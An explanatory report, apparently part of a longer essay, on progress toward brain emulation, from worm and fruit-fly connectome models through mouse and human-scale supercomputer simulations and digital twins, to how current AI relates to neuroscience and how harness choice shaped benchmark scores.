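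Electron microscope images don't directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. That depends on the chemical the synapse releases and the receptors that detect it. In worms, most neurons respond with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so the usual model, in which a neuron fires at a threshold, fits them poorly.

Some signals bypass the wiring. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and filmed which other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring. Some neurons reacted in less than a second to a neuron that had no synapse with them, often where one cell made a neuropeptide and the other had a receptor for it. Comparisons with mutant worms confirmed that signals outside the synapses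 explained part of the difference.

Modellers have had to fill these gaps with estimates. In the 2010s the OpenWorm project combined the wiring with models of ion channels and body mechanics. BAAIWorm, a newer model from China, works in a closed loop, in which simulated neurons move a simulated body and the movement changes what the body senses, which feeds back to the neurons. The model reproduces the zigzag path that real worms follow towards an attractive chemical. Schons calls both projects remarkable given their limited funding, but says they produce a small range of behaviour that is often inaccurate.

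A zigzag path is also weak evidence that the model's neurons work as the worm's do, because many combinations of estimated strengths could produce it. But progress has been slow partly because few people work directly on brain emulation, fewer than 500 worldwide by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate.

### From synapse counts to a fly's reflexes

A fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as a worm, yet its wiring has so far supported better predictions. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. They used point neurons, which follow two equations:

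dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input it is currently receiving. The voltage leaks back towards rest at a rate set by T, which is 20 milliseconds, while the input fades faster, at a rate set by τ, which is 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires a spike, returns to −52 mV and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike arrives at each connected neuron 1.8 milliseconds later and changes that neuron's g by a weight:

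w = sign × number of synapses × 0.275 mV

For example, a spike that arrives through 100 excitatory synapses adds 27.5 mV to g, but g decays so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so one such spike is not enough to make the neuron fire, but two at the same moment are.

Shiu and colleagues set the sign of each connection using software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images. They treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. The only number they tuned was the 0.275 mV figure, which they chose so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. All the other electrical properties came from earlier studies and were the same for every neuron.

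MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube that a fly extends to eat. Feeding was a convenient test because biologists had already identified the taste neurons and motor neurons in the map, and had spent years finding out which neurons between them mattered. Shiu and colleagues also ran new experiments, using light to switch chosen neurons on or off in living flies.

| What the model had to predict | Cell types tested | Correct |
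|---|---|---|
| Known sugar-responsive types respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Activating one of those types drives MN9 | 10 | 8 |
| Silencing a type that sugar feeding requires weakens MN9 | 5 | 3 |
| Whether activating a type lifts the proboscis | 106 | 101 |
| Silencing a type reduces the response to water | 6 | 5 |
| Silencing a type leaves the response to water unchanged | 5 | 4 |

The largest test, which covered 106 cell types, makes the model look slightly better than it is. Only 14 of them lifted the proboscis when activated, so answering "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right 95% of the time, and it found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct, compared with 84% when the largest test is excluded.

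The wiring mattered. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights at random.

The model also made some new predictions. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and living flies behaved that way.

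The grooming circuit provided an independent test of the model. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell, and recordings from living flies confirmed this, although the map alone might suggest that both would. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

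Some of the model's errors seem to come from biology it leaves out. One cell type, Phantom, makes real flies extend the proboscis, apparently by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits others. The model doesn't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting a silent one changes nothing. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, which the model omits.

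Shiu and colleagues also varied their assumptions. Accuracy stayed at 85% or more when they raised or lowered the tuned synapse strength by 30%. But when they made glutamate excitatory in the model, the false-alarm rate in the large test rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding. For these reflexes, knowing whether a synapse excites or inhibits mattered more than knowing its exact strength.

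This is good evidence that wiring can reveal which neurons take part in a reflex, even when the model neurons are very crude. It is much weaker evidence about how a fly behaves from one moment to the next. Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's exact firing rates, and the model cannot learn or become hungry. Its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, so it lacks the variety of cell types that Zanichelli and colleagues require of even a minimal emulation.

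### Finding the missing numbers by training

Another way to fill the gaps is to give a network the real wiring and let training find the missing properties. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, does this for 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The map fixed which cells connected, and training adjusted 734 unknown numbers, such as the strength of the synapses between two cell types, until the network could detect motion in videos. The researchers did not fit the network to recordings of neurons, but the activity of its cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

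The researchers needed to know that these cells detect motion, because this gave them a task on which to train the network. As with Lloyd Watts's model of hearing, the method would be harder to apply to regions whose function is less clear. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the network is based on a template of the visual circuit and does not reproduce any particular fly's brain.

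Training can also find the wrong numbers. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar built an artificial "teacher" network to stand for a brain, and "student" networks with the same connection strengths but different neuron properties. After training, a student's internal activity often still differed from its teacher's. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons removed most of the ambiguity. If real brains behave similarly, modellers will need recordings of neural activity as well as a map, but perhaps not from every neuron.

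Work on zebrafish larvae suggests the same. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped part of the brainstem and built a network model directly from its wiring. They predicted how individual neurons would represent eye position, and the predictions agreed statistically with recordings. As with the fly's visual system, they knew what the circuit did. Another model, simZFish, links a simple network for responding to moving scenery with a simulated eye and body, and has also controlled a swimming robot. No model can yet use the wiring of the whole larva, because the map is unfinished.

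### The fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats, shown beside a flickering display of simulated neurons. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, said, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes a co-founder's claim that this was the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

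The company gave a more modest description soon afterwards. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), its engineers joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body that other researchers had already built. Shiu himself worked on the project. The programs exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, activates the corresponding sensory neurons.
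2. Activity spreads through the brain model for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few output neurons that the team selected. One sets forward speed, two control steering, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers in the body turn these signals into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The brain model therefore influences when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but a controller trained to imitate real flies works out how to move its six legs. Eon Systems compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict where the car will go without modelling the engine. The team also set by hand how strongly each event stimulated the sensory neurons and how much each output neuron changed the movement. Eon called the simulated visual system, which supplied the flickering display, "decorative" because it had little influence on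 behaviour.

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord help turn the brain's commands into steps. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a forum essay, points out that Eon's model contains none of them. It argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation similarly objects that a body already programmed to walk can turn even random signals into plausible steps, which hides errors in the brain model.

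These are strong objections to using the video as evidence of an emulation. They do not show that the brain model contributes nothing, since its feeding and grooming circuits had passed tests in 2024. A useful control would be to run the same body with shuffled connection weights. If the fly still walked, groomed and ate at the right times, the wiring could not be the cause of that behavior.

Press reports made the evidence look stronger than it was. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reported that the system reproduced behaviour with 91% accuracy. That figure matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper, which tested a brain model without a body. It doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

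According to the forum essay, some neuroscientists accused Eon of misleading conduct, though the essay describes the combination of brain and body as useful engineering. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, according to the essay, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload, and so is any other model that uses real wiring. Eon itself cautioned that the work did not prove that structure alone could reproduce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

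More demonstrations followed in September 2026, when the complete male fly map became available. Hobbyists connected it to video games, including Beat Saber, in which players slash at blocks in time with music. Mineault found that most of the projects whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song and could not play others, and it hardly used its visual input. In some projects, a flexible trained program sat on top of the connectome and could perform the task whatever the wiring was.

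The male map fills one of the gaps in Eon's model because it includes the nerve cord. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model that researchers from the Janelia Research Campus presented at a conference that November. They linked each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to sensory neurons. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that of living flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons while the simulated fly walked forward made it turn.

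This is a better test than a realistic video because it compares the model's internal activity with that of real animals. But the model also relies on machine learning, and when the team presented it, other researchers could not yet run it. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who helped build the connectome, called the approach very promising and looked forward to trying it.

### Predicting activity without its causes

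Some researchers take the opposite approach and train networks on recordings of neural activity, with little or no attention to the wiring. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were watching videos, and trained a network to predict the responses. It also predicted responses to kinds of images that were absent from its training, such as moving dots, and needed only a little extra data to adapt to a new mouse. The researchers could also use what the network had learned about individual neurons to predict their anatomical types. But the network did not copy the cortex's circuits, so it is a simulation and not an emulation.

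ZAPBench, a benchmark that Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues published in 2025, tests programs on a related problem in zebrafish. Each program receives part of a recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva and has to forecast roughly the next thirty seconds of activity. Once researchers finish correcting the map of the same larva's brain, they will be able to test whether adding the wiring improves the forecasts. An improvement would be direct evidence that the map contains useful information about function.

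A model can predict neural activity accurately even if it is wrong about what causes that activity. Suppose neuron C makes neuron A fire after one millisecond and neuron B after two. A always fires just before B, so a model can predict B perfectly from A, even though A has no effect on B. If an experimenter silences A, the model will predict that B falls silent too, but the real B will keep firing.

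Recording every neuron does not always solve this. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B with a strength of 5 but also excites an inhibitory neuron that reduces B's response by 3, leaving a response of 2. The recordings would be the same if A excited B with a strength of 2 and the inhibitory neuron had no effect on B, as long as the inhibitory neuron's activity always follows A's. A connectome would show that the inhibitory connection exists, but not how strong it is. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by silencing the inhibitory neuron, which would raise B's response to 5 in the first case and leave it at 2 in the second.

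Perturbation experiments of this kind test whether a model has the right causes as well as the right outputs. The checks on Shiu and colleagues' model are persuasive partly because so many involved switching neurons on or off. Randi and colleagues found that the responses they measured predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want standard tests of emulations to include responses to perturbations and behaviour in a body, as well as forecasts of activity.

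### Why data is the main limit

Models of small brains support Zanichelli and colleagues' finding that data is more limiting than hardware. Shiu and colleagues needed about five minutes on a single processor thread to simulate one second of activity in a fly's brain, and Schons says that a modern laptop can comfortably simulate an insect-sized brain.

It is less clear how much biological detail modellers need to add. In the discussion below the forum essay, one reader argued that individual neurons matter less in larger brains, so crude models might work better as brains grow. Another replied that around a microgram of LSD in a human brain can change its activity profoundly, which suggests that a model could fail badly if it left out one chemical pathway. Large brains may well tolerate many small random errors, but that tolerance would be little help if a model repeated the same error in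 every cell.

Experiments could settle much of this, but little of the necessary data exists. Very few datasets combine the wiring and activity of the same animal, and those that do often lack the molecular information needed to identify receptors and ion channels. According to the forum essay, learning how each of a fly's thousands of cell types turns inputs into outputs would take years of guiding a glass electrode into one living cell after another.

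## What simulations at mouse and human scale have shown

Several teams have built models of mammalian brains without a map of the wiring. They start from what anatomists know about cell types and the links between regions, then use a computer to generate the individual connections by statistical rules. Supercomputing researchers call any run of such a model a simulation, although in the strict sense a simulation has to match the brain's outputs.

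### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in July 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, using an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the project focused on a single column of rat cortex, modelled down to the ion channels, and drew mainly on data from 15,000 experiments. In 2009 Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain within ten years.

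In 2015 the project published a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. The neurons had realistic shapes, but nobody had mapped their connections, so a program packed the cells together, found where axons passed close to dendrites, and kept enough of these contacts to match counts from real tissue. The model reproduced several laboratory findings it had not been fitted to, which is good evidence for the method. But a human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons, and Markram's ten years ended in 2019.

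Blue Brain, which ended in 2024, also built a model of 4.2 million neurons in the rat's somatosensory cortex, the area that processes touch. In the published reviews of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, a reviewer objected that the simulations did not represent an animal performing a task or feeling a relevant stimulus, and asked, "what do we learn from this work conceptually".

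In 2013 the European Union made Markram's much larger plan, the Human Brain Project, one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Markram presented it as the way to simulate a whole human brain. The following year, several hundred neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project. They objected to its narrow aims and its management, and many critics thought researchers had too little data about the brain to simulate it yet. In 2015 a mediation panel agreed with much of the criticism, and the project replaced the small committee through which Markram had led it.

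The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a human brain neuron by neuron. It built its tools for modelling whole brains around The Virtual Brain, software that represents the average activity of large groups of neurons. The project also left a shared data and software platform called EBRAINS, a detailed atlas of the human brain, and personalised models that doctors have tested for planning epilepsy surgery.

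Participants have usually defended the project by pointing to these tools. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, compares the results with the original ambition and writes that such attempts "fell largely flat". The tools are useful, but they are not what Markram promised in 2009. A shortage of computing power only partly explains the shortfall, because other groups were running networks with as many neurons as a human brain by the time the project ended.

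### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and other Japanese institutions presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron is a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, according to Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, quoted in GeekWire. The model calculates the voltage in each compartment and includes 15 types of ion channel, according to the University of Electro-Communications. This is the fifth level of detail in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, well beyond models that treat each neuron as a single point.

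One second of activity took at most 32 seconds to compute. Arkhipov said that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

SciTechDaily reports that the biological data came from the Allen Cell Types Database and the Allen Connectivity Atlas. The first describes the shapes and electrical behaviour of sampled neurons, and the second shows which brain regions send axons to which others. Neither lists all the synapses of any one mouse, and the largest synapse-level map of a mouse brain covers only 0.2% of it. The 26 billion synapses are therefore a statistical reconstruction. Their numbers and strengths may be realistic on average, but they cannot reproduce what a particular mouse has learned.

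The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state. The model has no plasticity, so its connections cannot change with experience. Arkhipov said it also lacks detailed sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how circuits respond). He said that all three require much more data than researchers have, and that creating a model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate.

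The run does provide a useful check on the hardware needs of emulation. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for it. Running 32 times faster, in real time, would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A human brain has roughly 8,600 times as many neurons, so the same detail would take:

2.3 × 10¹⁷ × 8,600 ≈ 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for this level was 10²², only five times as high. Human neurons are larger than mouse neurons and have more synapses, which could easily account for the difference.

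Arkhipov thinks a model of a whole macaque brain could fit on Fugaku. It would have six billion neurons, about 600 times as many as the mouse model. If computing time grew in proportion, simulating one second of activity would take over five hours. He was describing technical feasibility, and said a biologically realistic simulation would need far more experiments and modelling.

### Networks as large as a human brain

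At human scale, modellers have had to use point neurons. Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, simulated 86 billion of them with 47.8 trillion synapses. One second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about seven times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about thirty times.

The Fudan model is based on scans of a living person. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, here cubes three millimetres on a side. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows how much grey matter each voxel contains, which determines how many neurons the model puts there. A related technique, diffusion imaging, tracks water moving along bundles of axons, and the model uses the results to set the probability of a connection between two voxels. A program then chooses the individual connections at random, using those probabilities. An average voxel in the model's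 cortex has about 834,000 neurons, and the scans cannot show how any two of them connect.

In September 2026 Feng and colleagues reported a larger simulation on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their model has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, again with wiring inferred from MRI and diffusion imaging. It divides the brain into 19,968 voxels, so a table with one number for each voxel-to-voxel connection has about 400 million entries, and each number has to determine an average of 250,000 synapses.

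Research groups in Jülich, Germany, and Cagliari, Italy, have worked towards the same scale on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used to train most large neural networks. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues estimated in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) that the new JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. Tangermann's article wrongly presents this estimate as a demonstration.

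The largest network that Golosio and colleagues ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. It used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose rules did not allow a longer series of larger runs. To study bigger networks, they had four GPUs each build one share of a network, without building the rest, and measured the time and memory this took. No spikes travelled through these partial networks. The target network for JUPITER has 87 times as many neurons and 39 times as many synapses as the largest network they ran.

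The target is also approximate. Each neuron in the test network had 11,250 incoming connections, so 20 billion such neurons would have 225 trillion synapses, not 100 trillion. Golosio and colleagues claim only to reach the same order of magnitude as the cortex. Their test network was wired entirely at random, so any neuron could in principle connect to any other.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Source of the connections |
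|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat cortex (2015) | 31,000 | 37 million | Many compartments | Closeness of branches, and counts from tissue |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Atlases of cells and regions |
| Leonardo, largest run | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point | Random |
| JUPITER, estimate only | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Random |
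| Fudan, human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | Brain scans, then random choice |
| LineShine, human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Brain scans, then random choice |

### Why memory and communication set the limit

A supercomputer consists of thousands of nodes, each with its own processors and memory, joined by a network. When a model neuron fires, the computer has to do three things:

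1. It looks up which neurons receive the spike.
2. It sends a message to every node that holds some of them.
3. After the right delay, it adds the synaptic weight to each receiving neuron's input.

The arithmetic in the last step is trivial, often a single addition. Finding the right place in memory takes much longer. The receiving neurons are scattered, so the processor cannot fetch them in one block and spends most of its time waiting for data.

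Feng and colleagues' program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 24 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. This was only 1.1% of the combined peak of the 18,432 nodes it used, which is about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The mouse model used less than 2% of Fugaku's speed. Faster arithmetic units would therefore have helped both simulations very little.

A model can run only if the computer has enough memory for it. The whole-brain model on LineShine needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse. Memory also constrained a smaller Jülich model of 32 areas of macaque cortex. That model represents each area by one square millimetre, for a total of 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, but on one of the clusters each GPU had room for only one area.

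Messages between nodes in the LineShine model were too small to use the network efficiently. A network link reaches full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, but the average message was 357 bytes. If a link needs 8,000 bytes to work efficiently, a 357-byte message uses about 4% of its capacity. Each message also has to reach thousands of separate processes.

Feng and colleagues reduced this waste by using the time spikes take to travel along axons, which averaged about 76 time steps in the model. During this delay, the computer can bundle small messages into larger ones and send them while it calculates something else. This made the program between 1.6 and 3.6 times as fast as one that used standard communication methods. In a simulation of half a brain, however, doubling the number of nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 lowered the efficiency from 93% to 71%, because the calculations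 no longer took as long as sending the messages.

They also found a way to avoid storing the synapses. A random-number generator that starts from the same seed always produces the same sequence, so the program can recreate a neuron's connections each time that neuron fires and then discard them. In a test on 0.78% of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original.

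This method would not work for an emulation, because a generator can recreate only connections that it generated in the first place. An emulation would have to store the strength and target of every measured synapse, and change the strengths as the brain learned. In the same test, the compact index alone cut memory use to 65%, so storing the synapses took three times as much memory as recreating them. Human-scale simulations with random, fixed wiring therefore make the hardware for an emulation look closer than it is.

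Zanichelli and colleagues also identify memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits for mammalian brains.

### Size and behaviour

Researchers matched the size of large brains well before these runs. In 2009 IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons. Markram, who had made his own ten-year claim a few months earlier, protested that the model's neurons were far too simple to justify the comparison. Lu and colleagues' survey also includes an IBM run with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, which was 388 times slower than real time. Nobody thought this simulation had three-quarters of a person's abilities, although it had three-quarters as many neurons as a human brain.

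Thomas Nowotny, a University of Sussex professor who works on brain simulation, told New Scientist that researchers may manage "simulations of the size of a brain" but cannot make "simulations of the brain". Tangermann quotes these remarks, which Nowotny made when asked about the JUPITER plans.

In Tangermann's article, Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, argues for full-sized simulations because large networks have different kinds of abilities from small ones. This is plausible, and a full-sized model would let researchers test it without extrapolating from a smaller one. But large artificial networks acquired their impressive abilities through training, and a network with random, fixed connections has learned nothing, however large it is.

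Lu and colleagues at Fudan have made the most serious attempt to match a human-scale model to a brain. They used data assimilation, which adjusts a model to agree with measurements, as weather forecasters do with new observations. While a person evaluated images, the correlation between the model's activity and the person's brain activity was above 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. At 0.65, the two signals share a little over 40% of their variation (0.65 squared is 0.42).

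That is a respectable result for such a crude model, but not strong evidence that the model works as the brain does. Data assimilation is meant to make the two signals match, and many different networks could produce the same average activity in a voxel of 834,000 neurons. As with Eon's virtual fly, a run with shuffled connections would show whether the wiring contributes to the match.

Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the somatosensory cortex under normal and epileptic conditions, and the epileptic network fired less regularly. This may be useful for testing ideas about epilepsy, but they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking models and functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They expect better models of blood flow to help close the gap. They may be right, but the mismatch could equally come from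 the wiring. Whole-brain recordings of single neurons could show which explanation is correct, but none exist for humans.

None of these models has an accurate connectome, so none meets the minimum standard for an emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues proposed. The mouse model also leaves out the neurons outside the cortex, which make up six-sevenths of the mouse's total. Most of the other models lack the brain's variety of cell types. Adding processors cannot correct these shortcomings.

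### Digital twins of people

Some researchers now describe their goal as a digital twin, a model of one person's brain that they keep updating with new measurements. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues reviewed this work in 2026. They argue that measurement limits such a model more than computing does, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. They propose ranking models by how much biological data constrains them instead of by how many neurons they contain.

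The human-scale models rank low by that measure. Electron microscopes show synapses only in dead tissue, while MRI can scan the same person repeatedly but cannot show single neurons. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect twins to combine several kinds of data. Detailed maps of small samples would show how typical circuits are wired, statistics on cell types would extend this to larger areas, and scans would add the individual's anatomy.

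This is a sensible way to build a medical model, because typical circuits joined by a patient's own large nerve bundles may be enough to predict how a seizure will spread. But the model would not be a copy of the person, because typical circuits do not contain anyone's memories and skills.

The review classifies current systems, including the Fudan model, as partial counterparts of a brain because they do not continuously track the brain they represent. Jianfeng Feng, who leads the Fudan work, likewise separates what digital twins can do today from the long-term vision. A model in a 2025 study came closer to continuous tracking. It took in real-time signals from electrodes on the surface of macaques' brains, and its internal states distinguished awake animals from anaesthetised ones. That is a very coarse distinction, and surface electrodes miss most of the brain.

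Models called "digital twins" often do less than the term implies. Another 2025 review examined 149 studies of human digital twins from across medicine and found that only 18, or 12%, met the criteria of being personalised, updated over time and able to make predictions.

In November 2026, Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which has a different design. The project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the work, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. The Transmitter notes that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be.

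The Stanford team will use powerful MRI scanners to measure blood oxygen and flow, and magnetoencephalography to detect the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce outside the head. Blood flow changes over seconds, too slowly to track individual spikes, which last about a millisecond. Even an MRI voxel of one cubic millimetre would average over some 16,000 neurons, the number found in the mapped sample of human cortex. Magnetoencephalography can follow rapid changes, but it picks up the combined activity of many thousands of neurons and locates it only roughly.

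A model trained on this data might predict a person's scans very well, perhaps including responses to pictures or sounds that were not in the training data. That would make it a simulation in the strict sense, at the level of brain scans, but not an emulation, because training would reward any method that predicted the measurements, and the data would not show which neurons had caused them.

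## How far AI software has come without a copy of the brain

None of the brain models described so far can hold a conversation or prove a theorem. Trained neural networks can do both, although nobody built them from a brain scan or from an account of how a brain works. By late 2026 they matched or beat skilled people on many tests with checkable answers, but did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. Their designers did take some ideas from neuroscience, so it matters how much they relied on it.

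### What AI borrowed from the brain

The basic unit of a neural network is a simplified model of a real neuron. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described it in 1943 as a switch, much like a point neuron. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 made the strength of each input adjustable, so a machine could learn from examples.

*The Computational Lens* (2023) traces the key idea of convolutional networks to the visual system of primates, though much of the early evidence came from cats. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that responded to an edge at one place and angle, and others that responded to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of these two kinds of detectors, and AlexNet and its successors kept this basic plan.

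Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychologists' theories of how animals learn. Rich Sutton, who later wrote about the bitter lesson, helped to develop a version in the 1980s that learns from this error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the program's estimate of the total future reward from its present situation, r is the reward it has just received, and V(s′) is its estimate from the next situation. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than estimated and the program raises V(s). Engineers already had this algorithm when neuroscientists noticed in the 1990s that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. The neurons fire more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one fails to arrive.

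Two essential parts of current AI, backpropagation and the transformer, owe much less to neuroscience. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the loss, comes from calculus. It sends exact error signals backwards through the network, using the same weights that carried signals forwards. Real synapses mostly carry signals one way, and nobody has shown that brains perform the same calculation by other means. Google researchers developed the transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation, and it suited their chips because it processes all the words of a training text at once. Its "attention" is a weighted average that has little in common with human attention beyond the name, although *The Computational Lens* counts attention among the mental processes that have informed new designs.

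Some researchers think neuroscience has contributed a great deal to AI. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, describes advances in deep learning as "in large part enabled by breakthroughs in neuroscience". Dean, Fan and colleagues (2019) said in *Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* that many branches of neuroscience had enriched AI for decades. The brain also gave researchers a reason to keep working on neural networks through decades of poor results, because it showed that networks of simple units could recognise a face.

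The argument that AI owes little to brain research is that the ideas it borrowed are few, simple and old. Hubel and Wiesel made their discoveries with an electrode and a screen, without a connectome. Given enough training images, transformers with no built-in convolution have since matched convolutional networks at image recognition, so convolution was helpful but not essential. This would have been hard to predict in 2001, when Kurzweil expected engineers to need models of hundreds of brain regions.

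Neuroscience could still matter for future AI. *The brain as a blueprint* suggests that AI researchers test recent findings about how synapses change over seconds, how inhibitory neurons form small circuits, and how brain rhythms support computation. It concedes that the limits of neuroscience hold such methods back. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports a dispute about which level of the brain to imitate. Some argue that the brain's low-level structure is needlessly complex and that engineers should copy only functions such as reasoning. Koene, an advocate of brain emulation, compares that to reverse-engineering a processor by watching "five cherry-picked programs" run on it. This is a fair objection to inferring the brain's methods from behaviour, but developers of language models do not need to infer them, because training can find other methods.

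### Tests with checkable answers

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The corrected version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, so a score of 98% means solving all but one. A high score shows that a model can solve difficult problems, but the test doesn't measure whether it can choose a problem worth solving.

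ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a program copes with something new. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a route to winning. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the conventional software that connects a model to the game:

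- In the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000.
- In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best Standard score, so ordinary code for managing memory can matter as much as the trained network.

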